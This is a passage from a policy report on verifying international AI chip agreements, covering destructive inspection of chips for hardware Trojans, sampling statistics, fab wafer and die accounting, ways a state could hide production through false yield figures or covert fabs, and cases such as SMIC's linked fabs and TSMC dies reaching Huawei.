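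The gas also destroys the transistors' fins. An inspector who is worried about doping therefore has to take a good first set of pictures, because the next step destroys the evidence. Even a picture that shows the wells may not show a change to a single transistor.

A beam of argon ions then removes the wiring one layer at a time. A detector picks up the ultraviolet light that each material gives off when the ions hit it, so the operator knows when to stop. A microscope with many electron beams photographs each layer. The pictures of the second metal layer had such uneven contrast that conventional software could barely extract the wires, although early attempts with AI went better.

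A blind test with planted changes is missing at these nodes. Only four of the papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed deal with chips that have fin-shaped transistors, and none deal with the gate-all-around transistors of the newest processes. Their review leaves out papers mainly about Trojans, but it covers the techniques that a Trojan search would need. Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues (2025) report on RESEC, a project that set out to build a complete process for chips at 40 nm and below. Karadağ and colleagues also tried all 30 tools and datasets that accompanied the papers they reviewed, and could reproduce the main results with only seven.

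Government laboratories can probably do more than this. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues say it is used mainly in national security and supply-chain work. A Verifier could rely on a secret capability privately, but it would be of limited use in an agreement because the Prover could not judge whether an accusation based on it was sound.

### Opening many chips at once

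Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to speed up the work. A laboratory could strip a separate copy of the chip down to each layer and photograph all the layers at once. It needs to photograph the same layer on several chips anyway to remove noise, and it could do this in parallel. It could also divide up a single layer by using many electron beams or perhaps by slicing the chip. They cite mask-writing machines with 260,000 beams each as a sign of what is possible, though those machines draw patterns and do not take pictures.

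At the rate at which Puschner and colleagues imaged a 28 nm chip, one microscope would need 68 years to photograph an 800 mm² processor with 20 layers. Twenty microscopes working on 20 copies would need 3.4 years, or about 12 days if each had 100 beams as fast as the original one. A leading-node chip would take longer because its smaller features require smaller pixels, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this approach would be expensive, since it uses more equipment and destroys more chips.

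Using a separate copy for each layer makes a sample less effective when only some of the chips have been altered. If an altered mask has put the same Trojan in every chip, any copy will show it. But if the Prover altered only some of the chips, and changed only one layer, the laboratory will detect an altered chip only if it happens to take that copy down to that layer. Opening twenty chips this way, one for each layer, is then no more likely to reveal the change than opening one chip completely.

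Another option in the paper is to scan only the most important parts of the chip, such as the block that holds the root of trust. One ordinary single-beam microscope could photograph a layer of a 4 mm² block in about six days. Baker and colleagues warn that a root of trust could be a decoy with no real function, so the inspector would have to trace the block's connections to the rest of the chip. They add that the scan may have to include the memory that holds the first program the chip runs at start-up, since a malicious program there could vouch for itself. A partial scan would miss a Trojan elsewhere on the die, including the one described earlier that skips a memory check in the processor.

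### How many chips to open

In Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on guarantee processors, the proposal is to test about one in every thousand finished devices. Suppose inspectors pick each chip with probability p, and the Prover has altered n of them. One altered chip escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that the inspectors open at least one is therefore

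1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each chip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled (p = 1/1000) and 1,000 chips have been altered (n = 1,000), the chance of opening at least one altered chip is 63%, the example that Aarne and Petrie give. (Their footnote labels the formula as the chance that no altered chip is sampled, but it is the chance that at least one is.) For a 95% chance, about 2,995 chips would have to be altered. If only one is altered, the chance is 0.1%.

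| Chips altered | 1 in 1,000 opened | 1 in 100 opened | 1 in 10 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Aarne and Petrie would let inspectors save money by doing the most expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, on only some of the sampled chips. This would reduce the chance of catching a Trojan that only imaging can find to below 63%. If the laboratory imaged one in ten of the sampled chips, each chip produced would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imaged, and the chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 altered chips would be just under 10%.

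The same formula also works the other way round. If a share f of a large batch is altered and the laboratory opens k chips, the chance of including an altered one is 1 − (1 − f)^k. The size of the batch drops out. A laboratory with time for only 29 chips has a 95% chance of catching a Prover who altered a tenth of production, whether the batch contains ten thousand chips or ten million. To catch one who altered 1%, it would need 299. When an altered mask has changed every die, f is 1 and a single chip is enough. Opening a handful of chips thoroughly is therefore a good check on the masks and a poor one on a small number of special chips. (Inspectors could also draw wafers during production, which is a separate check.)

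All these figures hold only if the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens. If it misses half of them at random, the effective sampling rate is p/2, and the 63% falls to 39%. A larger sample makes up for this by giving the laboratory more chances to recognise an altered chip.

A larger sample does not help if the inspection method cannot detect the change. If a buffer is replaced with an inverter that has the same via pattern, the recognition rate is zero, and the formula gives a detection probability of 1 − 1^n = 0, even if the inspectors destroy the entire batch. Suppose the Verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that the microscope can show the Prover's Trojan. If 1,000 chips contain the Trojan, sampling one chip in a thousand has about a 32% chance of detecting it, and a larger sample cannot raise that chance above 50%. Past a certain point, money is better spent on another imaging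 method, or on a design without look-alike cells, than on opening more chips.

### One altered chip or thousands

Whether a 0.1% chance of catching a single altered chip is acceptable depends on what the Prover could do with that chip. Aarne and Petrie distinguish several aims. Evading rules on developing AI models would take many compromised chips. Breaking rules on deploying or fine-tuning a model could begin with a few, although large-scale violations would need more. One chip might be enough to steal a powerful model from the protected system.

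Sampling is well suited to the first of these. If a state altered 10,000 chips to train a large model in secret, inspectors who open one chip in a thousand would have a 99.995% chance of opening at least one altered chip. If they open one in ten thousand, the chance would be 63%. The state would have to take that risk again with each new batch.

Sampling by itself is close to useless against data theft. Inspectors would have to destroy 95% of production to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered chip. In the secure cluster that Harack and colleagues describe, one such chip exposes everyone's data, so the cluster needs some protection that still works when one chip is altered.

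Random allocation could provide part of that protection. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random selection of chips, so that a saboteur cannot steer a compromised batch to a chosen buyer. Otherwise, altering one chip could be enough, and sampling would probably miss it. If chips are allocated randomly and the target cluster receives 1% of them, then by the formula, a saboteur must alter 299 chips to have a 95% chance of getting at least one into the cluster. Inspectors who open one chip in a thousand then have a 26% chance of finding an altered one, and those who open one in a hundred have a 95% chance. Random allocation helps much less if half of the chips go to the target. Altering five chips would then give the saboteur a 97% chance of success, and inspectors who open one in a thousand would have a 0.5% chance of finding any.

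### Drawing the sample between rivals

Inspecting a sample fails if the Prover can guess which chips the inspectors will open, or if either side can lie about what they found. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes published on the Flashbots forum, sketches a procedure for parties that distrust each other. The manufacturer first registers every chip in the batch. A public source of random numbers that neither side controls then selects the chips to open. The laboratory publishes its results, and another random draw assigns the surviving chips to buyers. Whistleblowers could put down a deposit to nominate chips for analysis, which would help most against a saboteur who altered only one. The participants say they did not finish the protocol.

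One proposal is to slip some deliberately altered chips into the sample, to check that the laboratory is really inspecting them. This would also measure how often the laboratory misses a change. If it found the change in all 30 planted chips, the Verifier could be 95% confident that the laboratory's miss rate for that kind of change was below 10%. But somebody would have to manufacture the compromised chips, which might then go missing. A method used by Puschner and colleagues avoids this. A trusted official could give the laboratory an ordinary chip and an altered copy of its layout, and keep the true layout sealed until the laboratory reports.

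The harder problem raised at the workshop is that the analysis destroys the evidence. If the Verifier announces that it has found a Trojan, the Prover can reply that the pictures are fake or come from a different chip, and a half-dissolved chip can no longer use its secret key to prove its identity. The workshop notes suggest carrying out the analysis in public, as with some election recounts, or marking the hardware so that its remains are identifiable.

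Whether the two sides can repeat a finding depends again on how many chips were altered. If an altered mask put the Trojan in every die, they can open another chip from the same batch together and see it again. If the Prover altered only one chip and the laboratory happened to draw it, nobody can repeat the finding, and the accusation rests on photographs and witnesses.

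## Counting what a declared fab produces

Taking chips apart can show whether a fab built the agreed circuit, but not how many copies it made. A Prover could send 420,000 identical chips to declared data centres and 30,000 to a secret one, and inspectors could open every declared chip without learning about the secret ones. To find the 30,000, the Verifier has to account for every wafer that enters the fab and every die that leaves it. As far as is publicly known, no international inspectorate has done this at a fab. The published proposals take most of their steps from nuclear and chemical inspections.

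### From the declaration to the surprise visit

The Prover first declares its fabs, with the floor plan, machines, processes and monthly capacity of each. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry of production volumes, technical specifications and sales records. An international body would oversee the registry, perhaps one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

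Even a false declaration is useful, because a detailed lie gives inspectors more to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA it had bought the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

Inspectors then compare the declaration with the building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how OPCW inspectors tour the site, draw up a plan, carry out the physical inspection and review the records. At a fab, inspectors would look for undeclared rooms and note the serial number of every lithography machine.

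Wasil and colleagues suggest using a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to estimate an upper limit on its output. That limit may be loose. For example, a fab with three EUV machines, each capable of 100,000 exposures a month, could process 15,000 wafers a month if each wafer needs 20 exposures. If the fab declares 10,000 wafers, it could process another 5,000 without exceeding the limit. At 60 dies per wafer and a 75% yield, those wafers would provide 225,000 working dies.

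Counting exposures gives a more precise figure. Baker suggests monitoring production with instruments on the machines or their power supply. In this example, 10,000 wafers should need 200,000 EUV exposures. A count of 210,000 would point to 500 extra wafers, unless the fab could show that it had stripped and reprinted some faulty layers.

The inspectors also need to know how many wafers are still in progress. A wafer spends roughly three months in a leading-node fab, so a fab that finishes 10,000 a month has about 30,000 inside at any time. The records have to satisfy this equation:

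wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + increase in wafers still inside

A Prover that reported 667 good wafers as broken would gain about 30,000 working dies, so inspectors should ask to see the broken pieces. Cameras in the scrap area, the test area and the finished-wafer store would record what happened between visits, and seals on the wafer boxes would let inspectors avoid recounting wafers that nobody had touched.

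During a surprise visit, inspectors can pick boxes from the fab's records and ask to see them. At 25 wafers to a box, 30,000 wafers fill 1,200 boxes. If 5% of those boxes were missing or held blank wafers, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such box. The fab could keep running during the check.

### How a false yield figure hides chips

Once the wafers are finished, the accounts turn from wafers to dies:

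wafers finished × dies per wafer × yield = good dies

good dies − good dies later scrapped − increase in stock = dies sent to packaging

A fab that finishes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each produces 600,000 dies. If 75% of them work, it has 450,000 good dies. If the Prover declares a yield of 70%, the accounts show only 420,000 good dies, and the Prover can keep the other 30,000 each month without hiding any wafers.

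Over a year that comes to 360,000 dies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They also say satellites can reliably detect data centres only if they hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. One month's hidden production could fill three centres of that size, or a larger number of smaller ones that satellites might miss.

An expert could not dismiss 70% as implausible. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the simplest model of yield is

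Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. For an 8 cm² die, a 75% yield means 0.036 defects per square centimetre, and a 70% yield means 0.045. The Verifier might try to find the true defect rate from a smaller chip made on the same line. But for a 1 cm² phone chip, those two rates give yields of 96.5% and 95.6%, a gap of less than one percentage point.

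The Prover could understate its yield simply by continuing to report last year's figure, since yields usually rise as a fab gains experience with a process. Yield data are also a closely guarded trade secret, so a fab's reluctance to share them is weak evidence of cheating.

### Where the missing dies would show up

The table follows the example through the rest of the production chain. It assumes one processor die and five HBM stacks per chip, no losses in packaging, and no change in stock.

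| Monthly count | Implied by the declared 70% | Actual, at 75% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers finished | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Dies tested | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Good dies | 420,000 | 450,000 | 30,000 |
| Failed dies | 180,000 | 150,000 | −30,000 |
| Chips packaged | 420,000 | 450,000 | 30,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 2,100,000 | 2,250,000 | 150,000 |

The first two rows match, so instruments on the lithography machines would not expose the lie. The wafer test is the earliest place to catch it. To record a yield of 70%, the Prover has to list three good dies on each wafer as failures. Its records then show 180,000 failed dies a month, but one in six of them works.

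If those dies are still in the scrap store, inspectors can detect them by retesting a small sample. A random sample of 17 dies has a 95% chance of including at least one that works. The Prover supplies the test program and could make it reject particular dies, so inspectors should also ask which measurement each die failed and check whether the die fails the same way on another machine.

If the Prover has already taken the good dies away, the scrap store is 30,000 short. The Prover could fill the gap with dead dies from elsewhere, but individual serial numbers would make this harder. Many chips carry an electronic identifier, and *Silicon Provenance*, an article by the industry association SEMI, describes linking such records from the raw wafer to the final device. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya argues that TSMC must have an archive of the AI chips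 it has made in recent years and should protect it with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the records into one short number. If TSMC published that number, anyone could detect a later change to any record.

The Merkle tree would not show that the original records were true. If the fab had recorded a good die as a failure, the archive would preserve the false entry. The method is more useful if the Prover has to publish the tree's root hash before the inspectors choose which dies to retest, because the Prover then can't adjust the records to suit their choice. Badly damaged dies may also have no readable identifier, so inspectors would still need to count the scrap.

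Counting good dies also requires an agreed definition of "good". The H100's main die has 144 processing units, of which Nvidia enables 132, so it can still sell a die with a few defective units. A die with 20 defective units would fail that standard but could still do a lot of computing. The safest rule is to count every die until inspectors have watched it being destroyed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies a similar rule to AI chips, counting broken and surplus ones as working until the treaty's technical body certifies that they are gone. It does not make clear whether an unpackaged failed die counts as an AI chip. Negotiators would need to settle this, because otherwise the rule would not cover dies that a fab hides by reporting a false yield.

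The Verifier can also count packages. A bare die is of little use until a plant has joined it to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates this kind of packaging, with no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Packaging the hidden dies would require capacity for another 30,000 packages a month. However, TSMC both makes and packages the dies, so one company would hold both sets of records. Packaging figures are a stronger check when a different company does the packaging or when inspectors are present at the packaging plant.

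HBM purchases are the best cross-check because other companies hold the sales records. In the example, the Prover would have to buy 150,000 more stacks a month than its declared output needs. It could claim that packaging had ruined the extra stacks, but that would mean losing 6.7% of its purchases, and inspectors could ask to see the broken stacks.

This check depends on knowing which products the fab is making. Nvidia's B200 has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, so 30,000 hidden dies would need 120,000 stacks instead of 150,000. The check is also weaker if the Prover controls its own memory maker. That matters most for China. The draft treaty's notes mention China's emerging domestic supply chain as an exception to the concentration elsewhere. A Prover could also store the bare dies and package them years later, which would delay the evidence in the packaging and HBM records but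 not in the scrap count.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The IAEA has kept accounts of this kind for decades. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare the nuclear material at their facilities. Each facility is usually divided into several areas, each with its own record of stocks and flows. Inspectors check the records by counting, weighing and sampling the material. According to Baker, they typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, aiming to notice a diversion before the state could finish a weapon.

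Inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large losses, and precise measurements of a random sample to find small ones. For the most sensitive material, the agency wants at least a 90% chance of detection. It defines a "significant quantity", roughly what one weapon needs, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some critics think a state could build a weapon with an eighth to a half of these amounts.

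An agreement on chips would need a similar figure, but nobody has agreed on one. Baker's cost estimates assume that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips for a year. The fab in the example could hide 10,000 dies in ten days. The figure might also have to fall if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one way: an inspector can count dies exactly, but weighing and sampling nuclear material always involves some error. At a plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The uncertainty at a fab comes mainly from deciding which dies work, and retesting can reduce it.

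The IAEA's practice of "mailbox declarations" would also suit a fab well. An operator has to report certain material when it arrives and then hold it for a set time, during which inspectors may visit at short notice. A fab could file its test results on the day of the test and keep the failed dies for a week. Inspectors would then need only one well-timed visit to catch a Prover that falsified every batch, but they might miss one that cheated only occasionally, even after several visits.

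The IAEA's annual stocktaking would be harder to copy. At a large nuclear site, it can take up to ten inspectors one or two weeks and usually involves a shutdown. The example fab would lose about 15,000 good dies in a one-day shutdown. Baker estimates that inspections for AI would cost about as much as nuclear ones, assuming inspectors can verify a fab's output without stopping it, and warns that the cost could otherwise be much higher.

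Baker found no known case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the standard treaty safeguards. (Iraq planned to but never did.) That is encouraging, though an undetected diversion would leave the same clean record. The known failures involved secret facilities, a problem that accounting at declared fabs cannot solve.

### Watching the exits

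The best-known example of exit monitoring comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. The treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at sites that had produced these missiles. Under the INF Treaty and START I, a later treaty on long-range weapons, the two countries monitored three former assembly plants around the clock.

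In Baker's account, about 30 foreign monitors lived near each plant but did not go inside. A fence with sensors or cameras surrounded the site, and anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few designated gates, with advance notice. There the monitors could measure, weigh and, if necessary, X-ray it. The rules prohibited open underground passages and required notice before helicopters or cranes arrived. The monitors had their own power supply.

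This worked because a missile is large, and the monitors could ignore anything too small to contain one. If a fab hid 30,000 dies a month, each 800 mm² and as thick as a normal wafer, a month's worth would take up about 19 litres and weigh around 43 kg. Someone could drive them out in the boot of a car, or employees could carry them out over several weeks. To stop this, monitors would have to search every person, bag and waste container leaving a busy industrial site.

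New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, dropped exit monitoring for missiles, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. At a fab, monitoring the entrance would probably do more good than monitoring the exit. Baker suggests watching for undeclared machines and parts going in as well as chips coming out. A lithography machine is about the size of a bus, so it should be hard to bring in unnoticed.

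Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that in the past companies sometimes had one or more employees watch a production run at the fab and accompany the chips to their destination. An inspector could do the same for a small batch of security chips. A fab that finishes 10,000 wafers a month would need a large permanent staff of inspectors, including someone to watch the dies that the fab had declared to be scrap.

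### Telling AI chips from everything else on the line

Even if inspectors counted wafers perfectly, the Prover could report its yield honestly and still cheat by processing some AI wafers under the name of a phone chip. No instrument can pick out the AI chips among a fab's wafers the way a radiation detector distinguishes plutonium from steel, and TSMC makes thousands of products for hundreds of customers. To get 30,000 good AI dies a month, the Prover would need to mislabel 667 wafers, less than 0.7% of the output of a site that processes 100,000 a month.

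According to the draft treaty's notes, chip production is harder to monitor than missile production because a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function. The notes also say that current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. These claims can both be true because a packaged chip surrounded by memory stacks is easier to recognise than a wafer in a sealed transport box.

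The size of the dies on a wafer gives some indication of what they are. A camera can photograph the grid of dies, and if there are only 60 large ones, they are not phone processors, because several hundred of those fit on a wafer. But some network and server processors are also large, and a designer can split an AI processor into smaller dies and join them during packaging. Some AI chips also don't use HBM. Groq's first chips for running AI models kept their data in memory on the processor die, so a count of HBM stacks would have missed them.

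The fab usually has a much better idea of what it is making. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the few companies able to make cutting-edge chips can see much of their customers' designs, and that an analyst can infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking a finished chip apart. Inspectors could do this without examining every transistor. Infrared imaging through the back of the die is too coarse to find a Trojan at a leading node, but it might be good enough to show whether a supposed phone chip is mostly matrix circuits. One die from each suspicious product could be enough, provided the inspectors also checked that the other wafers under the same name were made with the same masks.

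A cap on the number of chips would also encourage the Prover to make each one more powerful. If a fab still made 420,000 chips a month but doubled the speed of each, it would add as much computing power as 840,000 of the old ones. The draft treaty deals with this problem for clusters by measuring them in H100-equivalents, each worth 989 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. A production cap could use the same unit, but inspectors would then need to know each product's performance as well as the number of chips.

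If AI chips were banned outright but the fab kept making other chips, inspectors would still have to check that none of them were AI chips, according to the draft treaty's notes. A complete shutdown would be much easier to verify. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to do this.

### Who would inspect, and how often

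Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include production tracking, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. The three plans below show how much detail is still missing. The first, Baker's, is meant to demonstrate that nuclear verification methods could be adapted to chips, not to recommend a policy. The second is from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), and the third is the draft treaty.

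| | Baker | Scher and Thiergart | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | International inspectors | International inspectors, with a central registry of production sites | A technical body set up by the treaty, alongside US and Chinese efforts |
| Main checks at the fab | Instruments on machines, purchasing records, floor plans, exit monitoring | Claimed capacity, cameras, staff interviews, inventory audits | Tracking from fabrication onwards, with methods left to an annex |
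| How often | Short notice and random timing, with no set number of visits | Continuous monitoring, with no set interval for visits | No interval given for fabs |

Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspection and continuous monitoring as highly feasible and estimate that it could be ready in less than a year. This seems reasonable for cameras, interviews and a count of machines, but optimistic for verifying yield, which would require inspectors who understand the test data and a fab willing to share it. Their inventory audits could expose the 30,000 hidden dies only if auditors counted and retested the scrap. Baker's instruments would not expose them, although the checks on purchases might if they extended to HBM.

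The draft treaty covers more of the production chain, since it includes HBM, testing, packaging and assembly. It also has the strongest response to a lack of evidence, which is to halt production at plants that cannot be tracked. Its weak point may be how challenge inspections are approved. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves them, and its proactive decisions need consensus. The article that sets this rule, read alone, might let either country block a challenge inspection of its own fab. Much of the routine work would be in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The draft suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

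Nuclear treaties are much more specific about timing. Besides the IAEA's intervals, Baker reports that the agreements between Washington and Moscow set annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections. The draft treaty does set time limits for data centres. States must update their registers of large chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. If inspectors visited the example fab only every 90 days, it could hide 90,000 dies between visits.

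Keeping inspectors at the fab permanently would probably work better than more frequent visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Scher and Thiergart put the number of facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. Even if each of 20 fabs had 30 people, as the missile plants did, the inspectorate would need only 600 people, plus others for the packaging plants and memory makers.

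## Finding chip production that was not declared

Even 600 resident inspectors would learn nothing about a fab that the Prover never declared. They could also miss an extra production line next to the one they watch, or a batch of AI dies that a customer ordered under a false description. A secret fab has to get machines, materials, power and staff without anyone noticing, while a hidden line can take all of these from the declared fab beside it. A customer with a false identity has nothing physical to hide, because a declared fab makes the dies openly and its operator believes the order is legitimate.

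### A secret fab

A secret fab might not have to be large. Suppose a state wants to add computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100s a year and can make chips like Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020. By Nvidia's published figures, an A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and an H100 performs 989 trillion, so the state needs about 317,000 chips a year. If 60 dies fit on a wafer and only 30% of them work, it must process about 17,600 wafers a year, or 1,470 a month. That is about 0.15% of world capacity at 7 nm and below, which is around a million wafers a month.

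Processing 1,470 wafers a month would take about 51,000 exposures, assuming 35 exposures per wafer for a 7 nm process without EUV. One modern lithography machine could do that, although the fab would also need many machines of other kinds.

Lithography sales are still the best place to start, because so few companies make the machines. ASML installs and maintains every EUV machine, so its records should account for all of them. Immersion machines, which print with 193 nm light through a film of water, are harder to track because they are much more common, both ASML and Japan's Nikon make them, and owners resell them. Sales records also show only where the seller delivered a machine. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a buyer can take delivery at a warehouse and later move the machine into any fab.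 Aarne and Petrie suggest registering chipmaking machines and making random visits to check that each is still on its registered line. These visits would reveal that a registered machine was missing, but they would not find machines that were never registered.

Machines also need spare parts and visiting engineers. Patel and colleagues estimate that if the United States used its full powers to block sales and servicing, China's existing advanced fabs would be badly handicapped within six months, and perhaps unable to run. A secret fab that relied on foreign machines would therefore keep leaving evidence, such as parts orders and engineers' visits, for years after it bought them. The Prover could get around this by ordering extra parts for a declared fab and sending them to the secret one.

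Purchases of materials are a weaker sign of undeclared production. Ansari describes research that uses customs records to find countries that chips pass through on their way to a restricted buyer, and analysts could track shipments of light-sensitive coatings or blank masks in the same way. However, customs records don't cover materials bought domestically. Trailing-node fabs also use 300 mm wafers, so buying an extra 1,470 wafers a month would not stand out.

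Electricity use might not stand out either. If each wafer takes 2,000 kWh to make, the fab in this example would draw about 4 MW on average, whereas 10,000 H100s in a data centre draw 7 MW. A real fab would probably use several times more than 4 MW, because its air filters run day and night however few wafers it processes, but many ordinary factories use as much.

According to Ansari, states can already monitor fab construction. Satellite images can show a large new building with gas tanks, a water-treatment plant and heavy cooling equipment, but not which node the fab runs. With more than 1,600 fabs and production lines in the world, the obvious way to hide a leading-node fab is to pass it off as a trailing-node fab.

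Recruitment could expose a secret fab, because experienced process engineers are scarce and colleagues notice when they disappear. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that some engineers on a secret Chinese project to build an EUV machine worked under false names. By then, the prototype had been finished for months. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for violations that inspectors miss, and cite the intelligence that led Israel to bomb a secret Syrian reactor in 2007. But intelligence can be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and a state with good evidence may refuse to say how it got it.

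Several weak signals can together give a high chance of detection. If five independent signals each had a 30% chance of exposing the fab in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But the signals are not independent, because a Prover that falsely registers the building as a 28 nm fab has explained the construction, the power, the wafers and most of the staff.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today. This is probably right for a fab built from nothing, but it is less convincing for a state that already has an experienced chipmaker and can move people and machines out of it.

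### A hidden line and the linked buildings at SMIC

Two fabs run by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, show how a declared fab could hide another one. Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that an automated overhead track, called a wafer bridge, joins them. One fab makes advanced logic chips and is on the US Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to it. SMIC says the other runs only older processes, so that fab can import many machines that the first cannot. The bridge makes the two buildings one continuous cleanroom. Patel and colleagues infer from this layout that the fabs share wafers or machines.

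Patel and colleagues found similar neighbours elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted startup, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. Another unlisted fab, Pensun, stands next to SMIC. The researchers conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, because nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in the country.

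Most of the signals that could expose a secret fab are of little use for finding a hidden production line inside a known fab. The fab has a plausible reason to buy the machines, the power comes through an existing connection, the engineers already work for the company, and satellite images show an industrial site where everyone expects one. Even visible equipment purchases can be ambiguous. Patel and colleagues estimate that a network of fabs tied to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27% from the year before, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Analysts outside China could see this spending and infer that capacity was coming, but not which lines would get it or what they would make.

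Inspectors on the ground have a better chance. They can walk through the neighbouring building, compare its machines with the register and watch what crosses the bridge. They should also keep one set of wafer accounts for both buildings. Otherwise the fab could send wafers next door for some of their exposures, and a counter on the first building's machines would miss those exposures. An agreement that gave inspectors access only to listed buildings would have the same weakness as the Entity List, because the Prover could put up a new building under another company's name.

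A Prover could also run the early layers of a wafer at one site and truck it to another, so there would be no bridge between them to photograph. Sealed wafer boxes and records of every arrival would help, but only at sites that inspectors already visit.

### Dense chips without EUV

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese fab, yet SMIC makes AI chips. Grunewald and Phenicie say SMIC began volume production on N+2, its 7 nm-class process, in 2023, five years after TSMC reached the same stage. A Huawei phone launched in September 2023 contained a chip made on N+2. According to Patel and colleagues, by October 2024 SMIC had also run tens of thousands of wafers of the main die for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, on N+2 and a roughly 6 nm process called N+3.

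This is possible because a fab can print one layer in several passes. The finest pattern a machine can print in a single exposure follows from

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ depends on the process. Fabs struggle to get k₁ below about 0.28. For an immersion machine, with a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, the half-pitch is 40 nm, so lines repeat every 80 nm. For an ordinary EUV machine, with 13.5 nm and 0.33, they could repeat every 23 nm. The tightest wiring in TSMC's first 7 nm process repeated every 40 nm, too fine for a single immersion exposure.

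To space lines more closely, engineers print them 80 nm apart, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and then remove the line. The two strips of film remain, leaving twice as many lines, 40 nm apart. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 20 nm. Another method splits the pattern between two or more masks and prints them one after another, but the masks must align to within a few nanometres.

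Each pass can damage some of the dies. Suppose a chip has 20 dense layers and each pass leaves 99.5% of dies undamaged. With one EUV pass per layer, 90% of the dies survive these steps (0.995²⁰). With three passes per layer, 74% survive (0.995⁶⁰). If each of the 40 extra passes takes a day, the wafer also spends 40 more days in the fab.

A company would usually find this too expensive, but a state might not. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC's yields on large dies are reportedly poor and that its advanced fabs would lose money without subsidies.

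An inspectorate that tracked only EUV machines would have missed all of this. It also has to track immersion machines and the film deposition and etching machines that repeated patterning uses heavily. Inspectors should visit a supposed 28 nm fab if it buys far more of these machines than its declared output requires.

### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. The United States had barred Huawei from buying such chips since 2020. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo said it had broken no laws and had never done business with Huawei.

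Patel and colleagues wrote that month of thousands of wafers obtained through Sophgo and other design firms. By March 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS had published a figure of more than two million dies, which came from government officials, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). At 60 to 80 working dies per wafer, two million dies would take 25,000 to 33,000 wafers. Notebookcheck puts the number of dies at nearly three million. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, and Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports an estimate that two million dies would make about 750,000 finished chips. That is well above the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Baker counts as a serious violation.

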